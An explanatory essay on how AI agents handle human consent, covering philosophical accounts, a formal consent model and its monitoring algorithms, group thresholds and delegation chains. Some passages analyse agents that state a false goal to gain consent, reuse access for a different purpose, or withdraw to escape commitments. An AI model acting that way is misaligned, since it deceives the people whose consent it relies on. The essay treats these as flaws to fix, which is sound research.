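# How AI agents represent, infer and act on human consent, and what happens to consent when agents delegate

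## What consent is and why agents need more than a yes

Consent is an act by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them or breach a norm protecting them. A norm is a rule in force between parties, such as a prohibition or a commitment. AI agents, meaning software that takes actions for someone, constantly deal with consent. An agent that books a table, shares a calendar or deletes a file has to work from some idea of what its user, and often other people, have agreed to. *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) gives a small example of how quickly this gets difficult. A person lets an agent send meeting invitations on her behalf and pass that permission on, so that other agents may forward the invitations. One of those agents then invites someone she did not want at the meeting.

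There was a yes at each step and nobody broke into anything, but the organizer has a guest she never agreed to. Apeiron asks "where does one consent end and another begin?", and whether the organizer has given up her right to decide who attends. A log entry that reads "approved" doesn't settle either question, because it doesn't record which actions, resources, purposes and time the approval covered.

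The organizer is the consent giver, the party with the right to decide about a resource. Whoever may then use the resource is the consent receiver. The organizer is also the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, likewise distinguishes principals, who are people and organizations, from agents, the software that helps them. A subagent is an agent that does part of another agent's work, and the sequence from the principal to the agent that finally acts is a delegation chain. "User" is a less reliable term. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so an agent can be another agent's user and also have a user of its own. The subagent's immediate user may therefore be a program with no rights over the guest list.

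### A power to change what others may do

Philosophers class consent, like promising and forgiving, as a normative power, an ability to change people's rights and duties directly. For example, whether someone who drives away in another person's car is borrowing or stealing it depends on whether the owner consented. According to *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022), an owner who consents temporarily waives the right that the borrower not take the car, which also lifts the borrower's duty not to take it.

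Consent removes one objection to an action, but others may remain. As Renzo points out, taking the car with the owner's consent may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the loan leaves the owner's family stuck for days. Likewise, an agent with valid consent from its principal may have other reasons not to act. An action can also be permissible without consent. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (Keiser, 2022) gives the example of someone who takes a car to drive a sick child to hospital.

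### What the act consists in

There is much less agreement about what a person must do to consent. The dispute matters for AI agents because they have access to messages, clicks and logs but no direct access to anyone's mind.

On the mental-state account, consent is a mental state of the giver, and communication only reports it. Theorists disagree about whether that state is an intention that the other person act, a decision to have no complaint if they do, or something else. The main argument for the account appeals to autonomy. If consent exists to give people control over their own rights, then choosing should be enough, and a permission should not depend on whether a spam filter caught the email communicating it. Renzo imagines a parent who sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the car. The parent cannot reach him and does not want him to become a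 thief, so the parent silently waives the claim against his taking it. Renzo thinks the son has still behaved disrespectfully but has not stolen, though he admits that people's intuitions about the case will differ.

If consent is an inner state, the person receiving it has to guess whether it has been given. *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (Bolinger, 2019) describes a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible only if the patient really and stably wants it. Arnold asks Beth to operate, but he may be insincere or wrong about his own wishes, and Beth cannot check. A conscientious surgeon might well refuse, and then Arnold goes without an operation he would have valued. Beth would be in the same position in a world that has consent if consent were itself an inner state.

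On the communicative account, consent is a public act, much like a promise. When Arnold signs, he takes on the risk that he has misjudged his own wishes. Bolinger takes no position on what the core cases of consent consist in, but argues that communicating consent and not cancelling it is enough to create a permission, as long as the receiver's best evidence does not undermine it. The behaviour that communicates consent must pass two tests. People in the community must generally know that it signals consent (publicity), and avoiding it must not unduly burden anyone (burdens). Telling a flatmate to feel free to borrow the car passes both, so the speaker cannot protest afterwards that they were not really thinking. But this account has difficulty with mistakes. Keiser argues that a person who outwardly agrees to sex she does not want has still suffered a wrong, even if her partner had no way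 of knowing and deserves no blame.

A hybrid account requires both the mental state and the communication. Medical consent looks roughly like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that treatment seems to require some outward expression of consent, while the patient's understanding and willingness also affect whether that expression legitimizes the treatment. Bolinger objects that requiring an inner intention brings back Beth's problem. Keiser objects that the hybrid account is too strict, since a woman who wakes her long-term partner with a kiss the partner welcomes does no wrong, even if the partner gave no signal. Keiser instead defends a pluralist view, on which it is wrong to act against someone's will and also wrong to run an unjustified risk of doing so. A mental state can remove the first wrong and a communicated act can remove the second, and which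 of them matters more depends on the context.

For agents, Bolinger's demand that consent be observable looks hard to give up, since software cannot be guided by a permission that leaves no trace. Keiser is still right that a person can be wronged despite a clean record of approval. One of Bolinger's cases closely resembles delegation. A nurse hands a doctor a consent form with a signature on it and says he saw the patient sign, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never signed. If the doctor operates, she is blameless, yet she wrongs the patient and owes compensation, because nothing the patient did caused the error. A subagent is normally in the doctor's position, because it receives a report of consent from another agent. However convincing the report is, it does not create a permission that the organizer never gave.

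### When a yes counts

Even a clearly communicated yes may not be valid consent. Singh collects nine criteria for validity from the literature and sorts them by the three kinds of validity claim that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas attached to every communication: that it is objectively true, that the speaker has the appropriate beliefs and intentions, and that the social context justifies it. Each criterion can fail in its own way when an agent asks for consent.

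| Claim | Criterion | What it requires | An agent case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | Others can observe the consent | The organizer is happy for invitations to go further but never tells the agent |
| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces the giver | An employer threatens to fire staff who will not connect their inboxes |
| Subjective | Truth | The giver's relevant beliefs are true and complete | The organizer allows forwarding in the belief that only colleagues can receive it |
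| Subjective | Capacity | The giver is mentally fit to decide | A user with advanced dementia tells a shopping agent to go ahead |
| Subjective | Cognition | The giver believes and intends that they are consenting | A user taps "allow" while trying to close the window |
| Subjective | Attention | The giver exercises their mental faculties | A user approves the fortieth request of the afternoon unread |
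| Practical | Statutes | The giver meets legal criteria such as age | A twelve-year-old approves a purchase |
| Practical | Power | The receiver does not subjugate the giver | A landlord's agent asks a tenant in arrears for access to bank records |
| Practical | Honesty | The receiver does not mislead the giver | A request to "share calendar" omits that guests' phone numbers go too |

Medical ethics uses a shorter list of criteria: capacity, information and voluntariness. The criteria Singh adds are mostly social, and they are the hardest for an agent to check from a click. Visibility is the exception, because a system can be designed to record what the person giving consent did. Singh presents the criteria as groundwork for research and doesn't build a system that tests for them, so it is still unclear how many of them software could verify.

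### Preference, intention, instruction, authorization and consent

Agents work from traces of what people want, plan, ask for and permit, and it is easy to treat all of these as consent.

A preference is what someone would like to happen. People can consent to something they don't want. In Bolinger's example, a host can allow a guest he dislikes to attend his party while hoping the guest stays away. People can also want something without consenting to it, as when the organizer would be delighted to see a certain colleague at the meeting but hasn't agreed to let any agent invite him.

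An intention is a person's own aim or plan. Some mental-state theorists identify consent with intending that the other person act, but this seems too strong. Renzo notes that someone may lend a car as a gesture of friendship without caring whether the friend drives it. Having a plan also does not give others permission to carry it out. If the organizer has a draft invitation to the finance director that she means to send next week, an agent that finds the draft and sends it today has acted on her intention without her consent.

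When a principal instructs an agent to do something, she usually also consents to the use of her own resources for the task, but her instruction cannot supply anyone else's consent. In Singh's example, Alice's agent posts a picture of Alice with her friends. The friends have an interest in where their faces appear, so the agent needs their consent too.

An authorization is permission to perform a stated action under stated conditions. It can come from consent, but also from a statute or a company policy. An authorization can also outlast consent, as when an access key still works long after its owner meant to cancel it. Apeiron criticizes existing systems for mostly treating consent as a form of authorization. An agent in such a system can look up whether an action is allowed, but it cannot work out when consent is necessary, who has to give it, or how giving it affects the norms already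 in force. Apeiron instead proposes a formal model that links two parties to an action, a goal and a set of norms.

### Consent that someone expresses, shows or never gives

People give express consent through words or a deliberate sign, such as a signature, a spoken yes, or a click on a button that states what it does. Conduct can also imply consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe, where silence signals consent by convention. Bolinger's tests limit what counts as implied consent. Friendliness and apparent flirting are a weak signal of consent to intimacy, and relying on them is impermissible when asking is easy and a mistake would mostly harm the other person. By the same reasoning, a user's habit of sending a folder to her accountant every March does not permit an agent to send it in April,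 because no convention gives the habit that meaning.

Predicted consent is a system's estimate of what a person would agree to, made without asking. The closest medical parallel is the presumed consent that doctors invoke for an unconscious emergency patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of that phrase. Saying that the patient has presumably consented goes too far, because she has done nothing, but it is more defensible to say that she presumably would consent if she were able to decide. An agent's prediction can only be a hypothetical claim of this second kind, and whether it can substitute for consent is disputed. Unlike the patient, the organizer can usually answer a message.

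### What notice and choice left behind

Computing already had a standard practice for consent, called notice and choice, but it gave agents very little to reason from. An organization discloses what it does with personal data, and people choose whether to go along. Singh traces the doctrine to Alan Westin's 1967 work on privacy. Solove (2024) writes in *Murky Consent* that the American practice developed in the late 1990s as industry self-regulation, with websites posting privacy notices and treating anyone who kept using the site or failed to opt out as having agreed. In a 1998 report, the Federal Trade Commission observed that people could exercise choice "by simply clicking a box on the computer screen".

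Solove argues that such inaction is not evidence of consent. He prefers the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires an affirmative act, but finds that it also fails because thousands of organizations request consent and even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with the data. In *Three Systemic Problems With the Privacy Notice Ecosystem*, a peer-reviewed review, Walsh, Piwek and Ramokapane (2026) conclude that users still ignore or misunderstand privacy notices despite decades of research and regulation.

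Notice and choice typically produces a flag showing that a user accepted some terms, but an agent cannot determine from the flag whether that acceptance covers the next step of a task. Singh writes that computing applies consent "in a purely uninterpreted manner", with no means of representing it or reasoning about it.

A single yes can fall short when a task has several steps. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia, where thirty experts judged that one-shot consent suits agents poorly. In their example, an agent booking a restaurant gives the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and the agent moves on to another restaurant, which the user might have preferred from the start. By then, the first provider already has the address. The participants also worried that consent without a clear scope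 can spread indefinitely, drawing people into dealings with parties they never meant to authorize, and that agents affect bystanders who never agreed to anything. These are expert judgements about likely problems, not measurements of how often they occur. The participants were also skeptical of asking before every decision, since cookie banners have mostly taught people to click through them.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a similar problem in generative AI. Traditional consent assumes that a permission is specific, that its consequences are foreseeable and that the giver can reverse it. A system that can make endless new material from someone's personal data undermines all three assumptions. Delegation strains them in a different way, since the organizer who allows forwarding cannot foresee who will forward what to whom.

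### More than opening a gate

Healey (2022) argues in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that consent matters partly because asking for it lets people share an understanding. Suppose Carla wants to borrow a book that Dan's mother gave him. Dan could control the book with locks and alarms, and he could release Carla from her duty not to take it by a silent act of will, but it would still matter that Carla asks. On Healey's Relational Model, asking lets them share an understanding that Carla treats Dan's decision as a limit on what she may do, and that understanding is part of what makes their relationship good. Healey argues that this value is missing from the Gate Opener Model, the view described so far, in which consent is a gate that the giver opens or keeps shut.

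Access controls are locks in this sense. They can keep an agent away from a guest list even if the agent's planning doesn't treat the organizer's decision as a constraint. It is less clear how far the objection extends. Healey makes his case for friendships and sexual relationships, thinks it may extend to other dealings between natural persons, and allows that it may fit arm's-length economic relations less well. It would be a stretch to say that the organizer and her software are missing out on a valuable relationship. The objection applies more naturally to the people at the two ends of the chain, since a colleague whose agent brings in an unwelcome guest may owe an explanation, whatever the permissions were.

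The model also implies what Healey calls a publicity condition, under which an act counts as consent only if both parties can observe it and both know that they can. He compares consent to a traffic light that two people can plainly see and one of them controls. This condition is hard to meet in a delegation chain. The organizer gives consent to her own agent but cannot see what later agents tell each other, and the agent that finally sends the invitation has only another agent's report that she consented.

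## A formal model of consent and its life cycle

An agent that learns of a consent has to work out what it covers and whether it still holds. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of writing consent down so that software can do both. It is the longer paper on the model that Apeiron outlines elsewhere.

In this model, consent is an action that removes the normative consequences, such as blame or a sanction, of infringing a norm that protects someone's sovereignty. The infringement must have a purpose and meet certain conditions. Sovereignty covers whatever a person has legal or moral rights over, including their body, goods and knowledge. For example, a host who invites people to a garden party waives the norm against walking into her garden, but only for the party.

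The paper adopts the hybrid view of consent, but the only mental state in its formal model is the receiver's stated goal. The model doesn't represent what the giver believes or wants, so in practice it works much like the communicative account.

### Four requirements

Apeiron and colleagues draw four requirements from the philosophical literature, one of which is that an outward act is both necessary and sufficient for consent. In their example, the owner of a suitcase at an airport has decided to abandon it but has told no one. Under the model, a passer-by who takes it does so without consent. Withdrawing consent also requires an outward act, so a giver cannot silently cancel a consent and then accuse the receiver of violating it.

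Each consent must also be unique, meaning that it holds for a particular receiver, action, goal and set of norms, and changing any of these makes it a new consent. The paper's example is a shop's recommender system that deduces from a customer's behaviour that she is pregnant, then suggests pregnancy products before she has said she wants them suggested. Uniqueness also stops a second agent from relying on a consent that names the first.

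Consent must also be feasible, meaning that the receiver can achieve the stated goal while following the agreed norms. If someone lets a friend ride a motorcycle, knowing that it is broken, the consent is not feasible because the friend cannot ride it.

Finally, time alone does not end consent. A parent who lets a child take the car and then goes to sleep is still consenting, even though nothing in the parent's mind is sustaining the permission. The two sides can agree on an event that ends the consent, but otherwise it lasts until somebody acts. This rule works better for a parent lending a car than for an agent that keeps its access for years.

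### What a consent contains

The model describes a system as a set of agents, human or artificial, each with its own resources, and a set of standing norms. These norms include prohibitions on using other agents' resources. An action consists of an effect and the resource it uses or changes. The state of the system is a list of the statements that are currently true. An agent needs consent when it plans an action, in pursuit of a goal, that requires or affects another agent's resource.

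A single consent, which the paper calls a consent instance, has five parts:

⟨giver, receiver, agreed norms, stated goal, action⟩

The agreed norms normally include at least one authorization and one commitment:

authorization = ⟨giver, receiver, condition, action⟩

commitment = ⟨receiver, giver, effect of the action, stated goal⟩

The authorization permits the receiver to perform the action while the starting condition is true and the expiration condition is false. Under the commitment, the receiver owes the giver the stated goal once the action has had its effect. Apeiron and colleagues require a commitment because it encourages the receiver to say what the permission is for.

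The parties can add other norms. Someone who lends a car to a friend who is moving house might prohibit parking it outside the old address because the neighbourhood is dangerous. When norms conflict, the newer one takes priority, so a later authorization overrides an earlier prohibition on the same action.

### The photo-tagging case

The paper's worked example is Case 122 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Facebook's early Tag Suggestions feature scanned users' photos and suggested who was in them. According to the database, the feature allegedly stored biometric data without consent, violating the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act.

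The model has two agents, a user and Facebook. The user owns a photo and an account, and Facebook owns nothing. The standing norms prohibit Facebook from scanning the photo, storing biometric data obtained from it, or deleting the account. The user then consents to scanning:

⟨user, Facebook, {authorization, commitment}, suggestTag, ⟨scannedPhoto, photo⟩⟩

authorization = ⟨user, Facebook, uploadedPhoto and not deletedAccount, ⟨scannedPhoto, photo⟩⟩

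commitment = ⟨Facebook, user, scannedPhoto, suggestTag⟩

In words, Facebook may scan the photo from when the user uploads it until she deletes her account, and if it scans the photo, it must suggest a tag. This authorization overrides the prohibition on scanning. No agreed norm covers storing biometric data, so the prohibition on storage remains in force, and Facebook breaks it by keeping the data.

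This diagnosis seems right, but a plain list of permitted actions would also have produced it, since the list would include scanning and not storage. The model adds the commitment, the stated goal and the life cycle, so its extra complexity is justified only if these additions are useful.

The case also raises a feasibility problem that the paper doesn't discuss. Recognizing a face usually means comparing it with stored data about known faces. If Facebook cannot suggest a tag without storing such data, it cannot follow the terms it agreed to. Apeiron and colleagues assume that the parties will settle feasibility during negotiation, and none of their algorithms checks it.

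### Seven states

A consent instance is always in one of seven states, five of which are final.

| State | Meaning | Photo case |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties have not settled the norms, and none are in force | Facebook asks to scan the photo, both to suggest a tag and to collect biometric data |
| Deferred (final) | The parties failed to agree | The user allows only tagging, and Facebook rejects that limit |
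| Active | The agreed norms are in force | Facebook accepts the limit and may now scan |
| Unrealised (final) | The authorization expired before the receiver used it | The user deletes her account before Facebook scans the photo |
| Renegotiate (final) | One party withdrew | The user changes her profile settings before the scan |
| Honoured (final) | The receiver fulfilled every agreed norm and achieved the goal | Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data |
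| Violated (final) | Someone broke at least one agreed norm | Facebook scans the photo and suggests no tag |

A consent can move from Negotiating to Active or Deferred, and from Active to any of the other four states. When an owner gives consent that nobody asked for, there is no negotiation. Apeiron explains that the owner simply puts the norms in force.

"Deferred" and "Renegotiate" are both final, although their names suggest a pause. Parties who want to try again need a new instance. This follows from uniqueness, since changed terms make a different consent. Depending on the system, the new instance may require a full negotiation or just an edited setting.

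### The algorithms

Four algorithms apply the model. The first determines whether an agent needs consent for an action. It looks up who owns the resource. If the agent owns it, or the standing norms already contain the owner's authorization for the action, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the name of the owner to ask. For example, a user can delete her own account without anyone's consent, but Facebook needs her consent before it scans her photo. If hackers take over her account and she authorizes Facebook to delete it, Facebook does not have to ask again before doing so.

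The second algorithm solicits consent. It creates an instance with no agreed norms, marks it Negotiating, and has the agent state a goal. If the negotiation succeeds, the algorithm fills in the norms and marks the instance Active. Otherwise, it leaves the norms empty and marks the instance Deferred. The goal may change during the negotiation. In one example, Facebook's initial goal is to suggest a tag and collect biometric data. The user agrees only to the tag, so the goal becomes to suggest a tag and not collect biometric data.

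The paper treats the negotiation as a black box, which can be an ordinary consent request on a web page. The algorithm doesn't check whether the resulting agreement was informed, freely given, or met any other criterion for valid consent.

The third algorithm combines these two. An agent with a goal and a planned action checks whether it needs consent, decides what goal to state, and asks. If the owner agrees, the algorithm adds the new consent to the standing norms, so that later checks include it. Apeiron and colleagues deliberately let the stated goal differ from the agent's real one, since agents can be insincere. They write that the model helps identify insincerity and deception, but it can do so only when the deception leads the agent to break a norm. For example, a company that wants data about faces but says it wants to suggest tags will look honest as long as it does suggest them.

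The fourth algorithm monitors active consents. For each one, it asks the following questions in order and stops at the first yes:

1. Has the authorization expired without the action having happened? Then the consent is Unrealised.
2. Has anyone broken an agreed norm? Then it is Violated.
3. Has the receiver fulfilled all the agreed norms? Then it is Honoured.
4. Has either party stated that they withdraw? Then it moves to Renegotiate.

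If every answer is no, the consent stays Active.

### Where the checks fail

The nine use cases in the paper all come out as they should, but small changes to the story produce wrong answers.

The commitment has no deadline, and under the model a receiver violates it whenever the triggering effect is true and the goal is still false. Suppose Facebook scans a photo and needs two seconds to suggest a tag. If the monitor runs after one second, it finds a scanned photo with no tag and marks the consent Violated. That state is final, so the later suggestion does not change it. Facebook can reach Honoured only if no check falls between the scan and the tag. Many agents would need longer. An agent that reads someone's calendar to arrange a meeting may need days to get everyone to agree on a time, and it would be in violation from the moment it opened the calendar.

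Adding a deadline would fix the timing, but it is less clear that the receiver should owe the result at all. Someone who borrows a ladder to paint a house and then gives up on painting has arguably wronged nobody, yet under the model the loan ends in a violation. Stating a goal is enough to tell the giver what the permission is for, and also promising to achieve it makes consent look more like a contract. Apeiron and colleagues partly recognize this, since they don't require a commitment when the consent is unsolicited.

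The monitor can also miss the storage of biometric data, the act that made Case 122 an incident, because it checks only the agreed norms and the ban on storing such data is a standing norm. If Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and stores the data, the monitor marks the consent Honoured because Facebook has stayed within the authorization and kept the commitment as written. The revised goal excludes collecting biometric data, but the commitment in the worked case requires only a tag.

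The user could close this gap by getting Facebook to agree to an explicit prohibition on storage, which the model allows. Even then, the monitor checks only active consents. Once Facebook has suggested the tag and the instance has become Honoured, storing the data a week later would not change that label. The storage would still breach the prohibition, and an agent that ran the first algorithm beforehand would learn that it had to ask. So the model can guide an agent that is trying to comply, but its record of which consents people honoured is less reliable.

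Uniqueness ties a consent to a goal, but the first algorithm compares only the parties and the action when it looks for an existing authorization. Suppose Facebook has permission to scan a photo to suggest tags, and while that consent is active it plans to scan the photo again for advertising. The algorithm finds the authorization to scan and requires no further consent. Comparing the new goal with the stated one would easily fix this. Without that check, an agent could gain access for a harmless purpose and then use it for any other.

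The monitor checks for withdrawal last, so it can miss one. Suppose the user withdraws consent on Monday morning, Facebook scans the photo and suggests a tag at noon, and the monitor next runs in the evening. At that point, the authorization has not expired, and Facebook has broken none of the agreed norms and fulfilled all of them. The monitor therefore marks the consent Honoured without checking for withdrawal, even though Facebook scanned the photo after the user withdrew consent.

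The problem arises because the state records what is true now but not the order in which events happened. Running the monitor after every change would avoid this, but the paper doesn't specify how often it runs, and a system spread over several companies may not be able to check that often. Treating withdrawal as an expiration condition and recording when each event occurred would be safer. Simply moving the withdrawal check to the top would create the opposite problem, because a receiver could then break a norm and withdraw before the monitor noticed.

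Apeiron and colleagues reason that either side may withdraw consent, because both must agree to it for as long as it lasts. The giver should plainly be able to withdraw, but the same right offers the receiver a way out of its commitment. The model happens to block this because the commitment has no deadline. A scan without a tag is an immediate violation, so Facebook gains nothing by withdrawing afterwards. If Facebook had a day to suggest the tag, it could scan the photo, withdraw within the hour and have no further duty to the user. A better rule would probably let the giver end the permission at any time, and let the receiver give it up without escaping duties it has already triggered.

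Anyone who implements the model will also need to correct two slips in the notation. The definition of a consent instance lists the giver first, but the algorithms list the receiver first. In the hacked-account example, the expiration condition is that the account has not been deleted, so the consent would expire as soon as the user gave it. The condition should presumably be that the account has been deleted.

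These faults don't affect the basic record of who permits whom to do what, for which goal, and until when. That record is already a large improvement on a log entry that reads "approved", but the monitor needs more work before anyone could rely on its verdicts.

### Simulations and language models

Apeiron and colleagues worked through their use cases on paper. They say the main work left is to build the model into a real multiagent system and run user studies.

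*Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, applied the model to a simulation of resource sharing among agents with three personas. It varied how sensitive the agents were to consent and examined the consequences for the whole system and for each persona. It also examined whether large language models could take in the consent model and reason about it, and concludes that this is feasible.

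Feasibility is a low bar, because a language model that can explain the difference between Unrealised and Violated may still lose track of a consent during a long task. Simulated agents also cannot show whether the formal model matches what people mean by consent, because their personas follow rules that a researcher wrote.

Apeiron plans a user study on that question to compare the model's outcomes with those people expect. The study could test the doubtful verdicts, for example by asking whether someone who borrows a ladder and never paints has violated anything. Apeiron also plans to simulate pairs of agents in which both, one or neither uses the model. The mixed pairs may be the most informative, since an agent on the open internet will often deal with others that keep no such records.

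### When several people share a resource

The model gives each resource exactly one owner. Apeiron and colleagues adopt this rule for simplicity and leave group ownership to future work, but it causes a problem in their own example. The photo belongs to the user who uploaded it, and storing biometric data counts as an action on her photo. If the photo shows her friends, she could therefore authorize Facebook to store data about their faces. Yet they interpret the Illinois law as giving people sovereignty over their own biometric data. The same problem arises in Singh's example, where Alice's agent posts a picture of her with friends.

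The obvious extension is to have the first algorithm return everyone with a claim on the resource, and to require all of them to agree. Each person could set conditions, and the agent would have to satisfy them all. This protects people well, and for a photo of five friends it may take only a few messages. It becomes harder when someone doesn't answer or uses a veto to extract a favour, or when two people set incompatible conditions. The agent also has to know who is in the picture, and it may be unable to find out without using the face recognition that is in dispute.

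#### Weighing people's stakes

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, offers a rule that can express both unanimity and weaker standards. The axiom is that a commitment should bind only those who authorized it, with each party's standing weighted by its stake in the outcome. Let sᵢ be person i's stake, and let cᵢ be 1 if that person consents and 0 if not. For a threshold θ (theta) between 0 and 1, the group authorizes a decision when

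Σ sᵢcᵢ ≥ θ · Σ sᵢ

so the people who consent must hold at least a fraction θ of the total stake. At θ = 1, everyone with any stake must agree. Farzulla insists that only this case satisfies the axiom. Lower thresholds are practical relaxations, and they bind some people to a decision that they did not authorize.

Suppose five friends appear in a party photo and one of them wants an agent to post it. Mara, a teacher, is holding a drink, and her stake is 5, while everyone else's is 1. If the other four agree and Mara refuses, 80% of the people consent, but they hold only 4/9 of the stake, or about 44%. The photo stays private if posting requires a majority of the stake, though the agent could post it if a majority of the people were enough.

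The weights protect Mara, but they can also give her too much power. If she and one friend want the photo posted and the other three object, the two win with 6/9 of the stake. Under unanimity, the size of the stakes doesn't matter, because anyone with a stake above zero can block the decision.

The reliability of a threshold rule depends on how accurately the stakes are estimated. If Mara's stake is 3 instead of 5, the four friends who agree hold 4/7 of the total stake, or about 57%, and the agent may post the photo over her objection. Farzulla recommends calculating the result across the whole range of plausible stakes. If the answer changes within that range, as it does here between 3 and 5, the case is unresolved, and an agent could reasonably decide not to post the photo.

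The result also depends on how the agent counts missing answers. With Mara's stake at 3 and one of the four friends silent, the consenting share is 43% if silence counts as a no and 57% if it counts as a yes. Farzulla warns against treating silence as agreement by default. If consent must be unanimous, one missing answer prevents the agent from confirming that it has authorization.

People also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes, as Mara does if she knows that a stake of 5 would let her block the photo and a stake of 3 would not. Farzulla suggests auditable measures of exposure, and perhaps caps, but does not solve the problem. Farzulla also argues that rights others may not trade away must limit what the group can decide before anyone adds up stakes. Otherwise, many small benefits could outweigh a serious wrong to one person. On the reading of the Illinois law above, each friend's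 face data would fall under such a limit, so the group might vote on posting the photo but not on storing a template of Mara's face.

The threshold rule is a definition, and no experiment supports it. Farzulla tested a different part of the framework, a formula that uses the stakes, the alignment of the parties' objectives, and missing information to predict how much friction a decision will cause. Friction was in the subtitle of the paper's first version, posted in January 2026, but by August the formula had failed in simulations of learning agents sharing resources. A model that treated the factors separately predicted the results better, and two of the factors interacted in the opposite direction to what the formula implies. The simulations contained no acts of authorization, so they do not test the threshold rule. The work also leads Farzulla to warn that smooth coordination does not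 establish a group's consent, because people may be staying quiet out of fear or because they have no way to leave.

A threshold would also change the life cycle. The two-party model has a single withdrawal signal, which ends the consent. If several owners must agree unanimously, one withdrawal should do the same. Under a lower threshold, the agent would have to recalculate the share of owners who consent and might find that the group still authorizes the action, in which case the withdrawal would have no effect. Apeiron lists the life cycle of multi-party consent as an open research question, and this seems to be one of its hardest parts.

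#### Asking an assembly

Unanimity and thresholds both require a list of the people affected. Nobody can draw up that list for a platform with millions of photos, many of them showing strangers. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz et al., 2026) proposes that a consent assembly decide in such cases. It would work like a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public study a policy question and make recommendations.

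A regulator or a company would submit a written request describing the data processing, the reasons for it and its possible effects. A neutral body, perhaps a data protection authority, would then choose the assembly's members by lottery so that they reflect the population's demographics and possibly its range of attitudes to privacy. Existing citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and seat 30 to 200. The members would hear from companies, independent experts and advocacy groups, and then deliberate in small groups and as a whole.

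Members of an assembly could accept the processing, accept it with conditions, or reject it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of the members support. Each assembly would consider a purpose, such as measuring advertising, because holding one for every company would be impractical. When the technology or the law changed, a new assembly with new members would revisit the question.

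One of their two imagined cases resembles the photo example. An AI start-up offers to pay several platforms for images their users have uploaded, so that it can train an image-generating model. The users once agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but they could not have foreseen this use. Some have since deleted their accounts, and many of the people in the pictures never had one. The assembly includes both users and non-users, and the authority holds a separate assembly for women and racialized people because AI systems have harmed those groups. In the story, the members refuse and conclude that the original consent does not cover training, as the uniqueness requirement also implies.

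The assembly in this story and its verdict are fictional. Kyi and colleagues used speculative design, a method for imagining alternatives to current practice, and asked an outside expert on citizens' assemblies to check that the cases were realistic. They point to research on real assemblies, in which three quarters of proposed policies won the support of more than 90% of members. That suggests an assembly could often reach the 75% mark, but it doesn't show that the millions of people outside it would agree or that companies would follow the result.

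The 75% here is also quite different from a threshold of 0.75 in Farzulla's rule. It counts only members of a sample, and most of the affected people have done nothing. It also weights the sample members equally and does not directly measure how much of the total stake they represent.

Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal reduces individual autonomy and that companies might try to influence assembly members. They also acknowledge that a collective decision may not be specific enough for European data protection law, and suggest that assemblies could instead recommend defaults that individuals accept or change. Their main safeguard is that anyone may opt out. However, an opt-out helps only people who know about it, and if silence counts as agreement, the proposal brings back one of the worst features of notice and choice. An opt-out also does little for a stranger in the background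 of someone else's photo, who has no account in which to change a setting.

An assembly's approval is therefore better understood as authorization by public policy than as the consent of everyone it affects. It could still be useful to agents, especially as a default for bystanders whom nobody can ask. It would be wrong for the photo of five friends, because Mara is easy to reach and objects to this particular picture.

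## Rules for passing consent from one agent to another

Suppose the meeting organizer has agreed to let her calendar agent send invitations, and it hands the job to a scheduling agent run by another company. If she agreed only to the calendar agent acting for her, the scheduling agent needs a new agreement. It matters less which agent sends the invitations if she mainly agreed to have them sent. On a middle view, her consent covers the scheduling agent only if she allowed the calendar agent to pass it on.

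### Does consent to one agent cover the next?

Under the strict rule, consent never passes from one agent to another. This follows from the uniqueness requirement of Apeiron and colleagues, which ties each consent to one receiver. The best argument for the rule is that people choose whom they trust as well as what they allow. Someone who lends a friend a car has judged that friend's driving. The friend's cousin may drive just as well, but the owner had no chance to judge that. With software, the choice of receiver also affects who holds the data, how long they keep it and who else they work for.

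Deciding what counts as a different receiver is difficult. An agent may start five copies of itself, on the same machine and with the same instructions, to search five calendars. Asking the organizer to approve each copy would protect nothing she cares about. A patient who agrees to a blood test at a clinic doesn't have to consent again when the nurses change shift, because her agreement was with the clinic. Singh's distinction between principals and the software that helps them suggests treating agents the same way. The receiver arguably hasn't changed if one company runs all the copies for the same user, but it has changed if the subagent belongs to an airline or a data broker. The strict answer is much more plausible when the receivers are organizations than when they are individual programs.

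On the middle view, an agent can pass consent on only if the person who gave it allowed onward delegation. This view rests on the difference between having permission to do something and having the power to permit others to do it. A houseguest may use the kitchen but can't invite the neighbours to use it, unless the host has given the guest that power too. In *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, Haklidir (2026) builds this rule into a consent record with a delegation flag that is off by default.

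In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu (2026) reaches a similar position from theories of delegation in organizations. Mateescu's five conditions for legitimate delegation are authorization, bounded scope, oversight that users can follow, a way to contest what the system does, and preservation of people's own practical abilities. Merely using a product or accepting its general terms does not count as authorization, and users must be able to revoke authorization. Bounded scope is especially important when a system can bring in further agents as it works, and may require spending limits or renewed authorization in certain contexts. Mateescu turns the conditions into assessment questions and applies them to Microsoft's Copilot Actions as an illustration, but does not test whether different auditors would reach the same verdicts.

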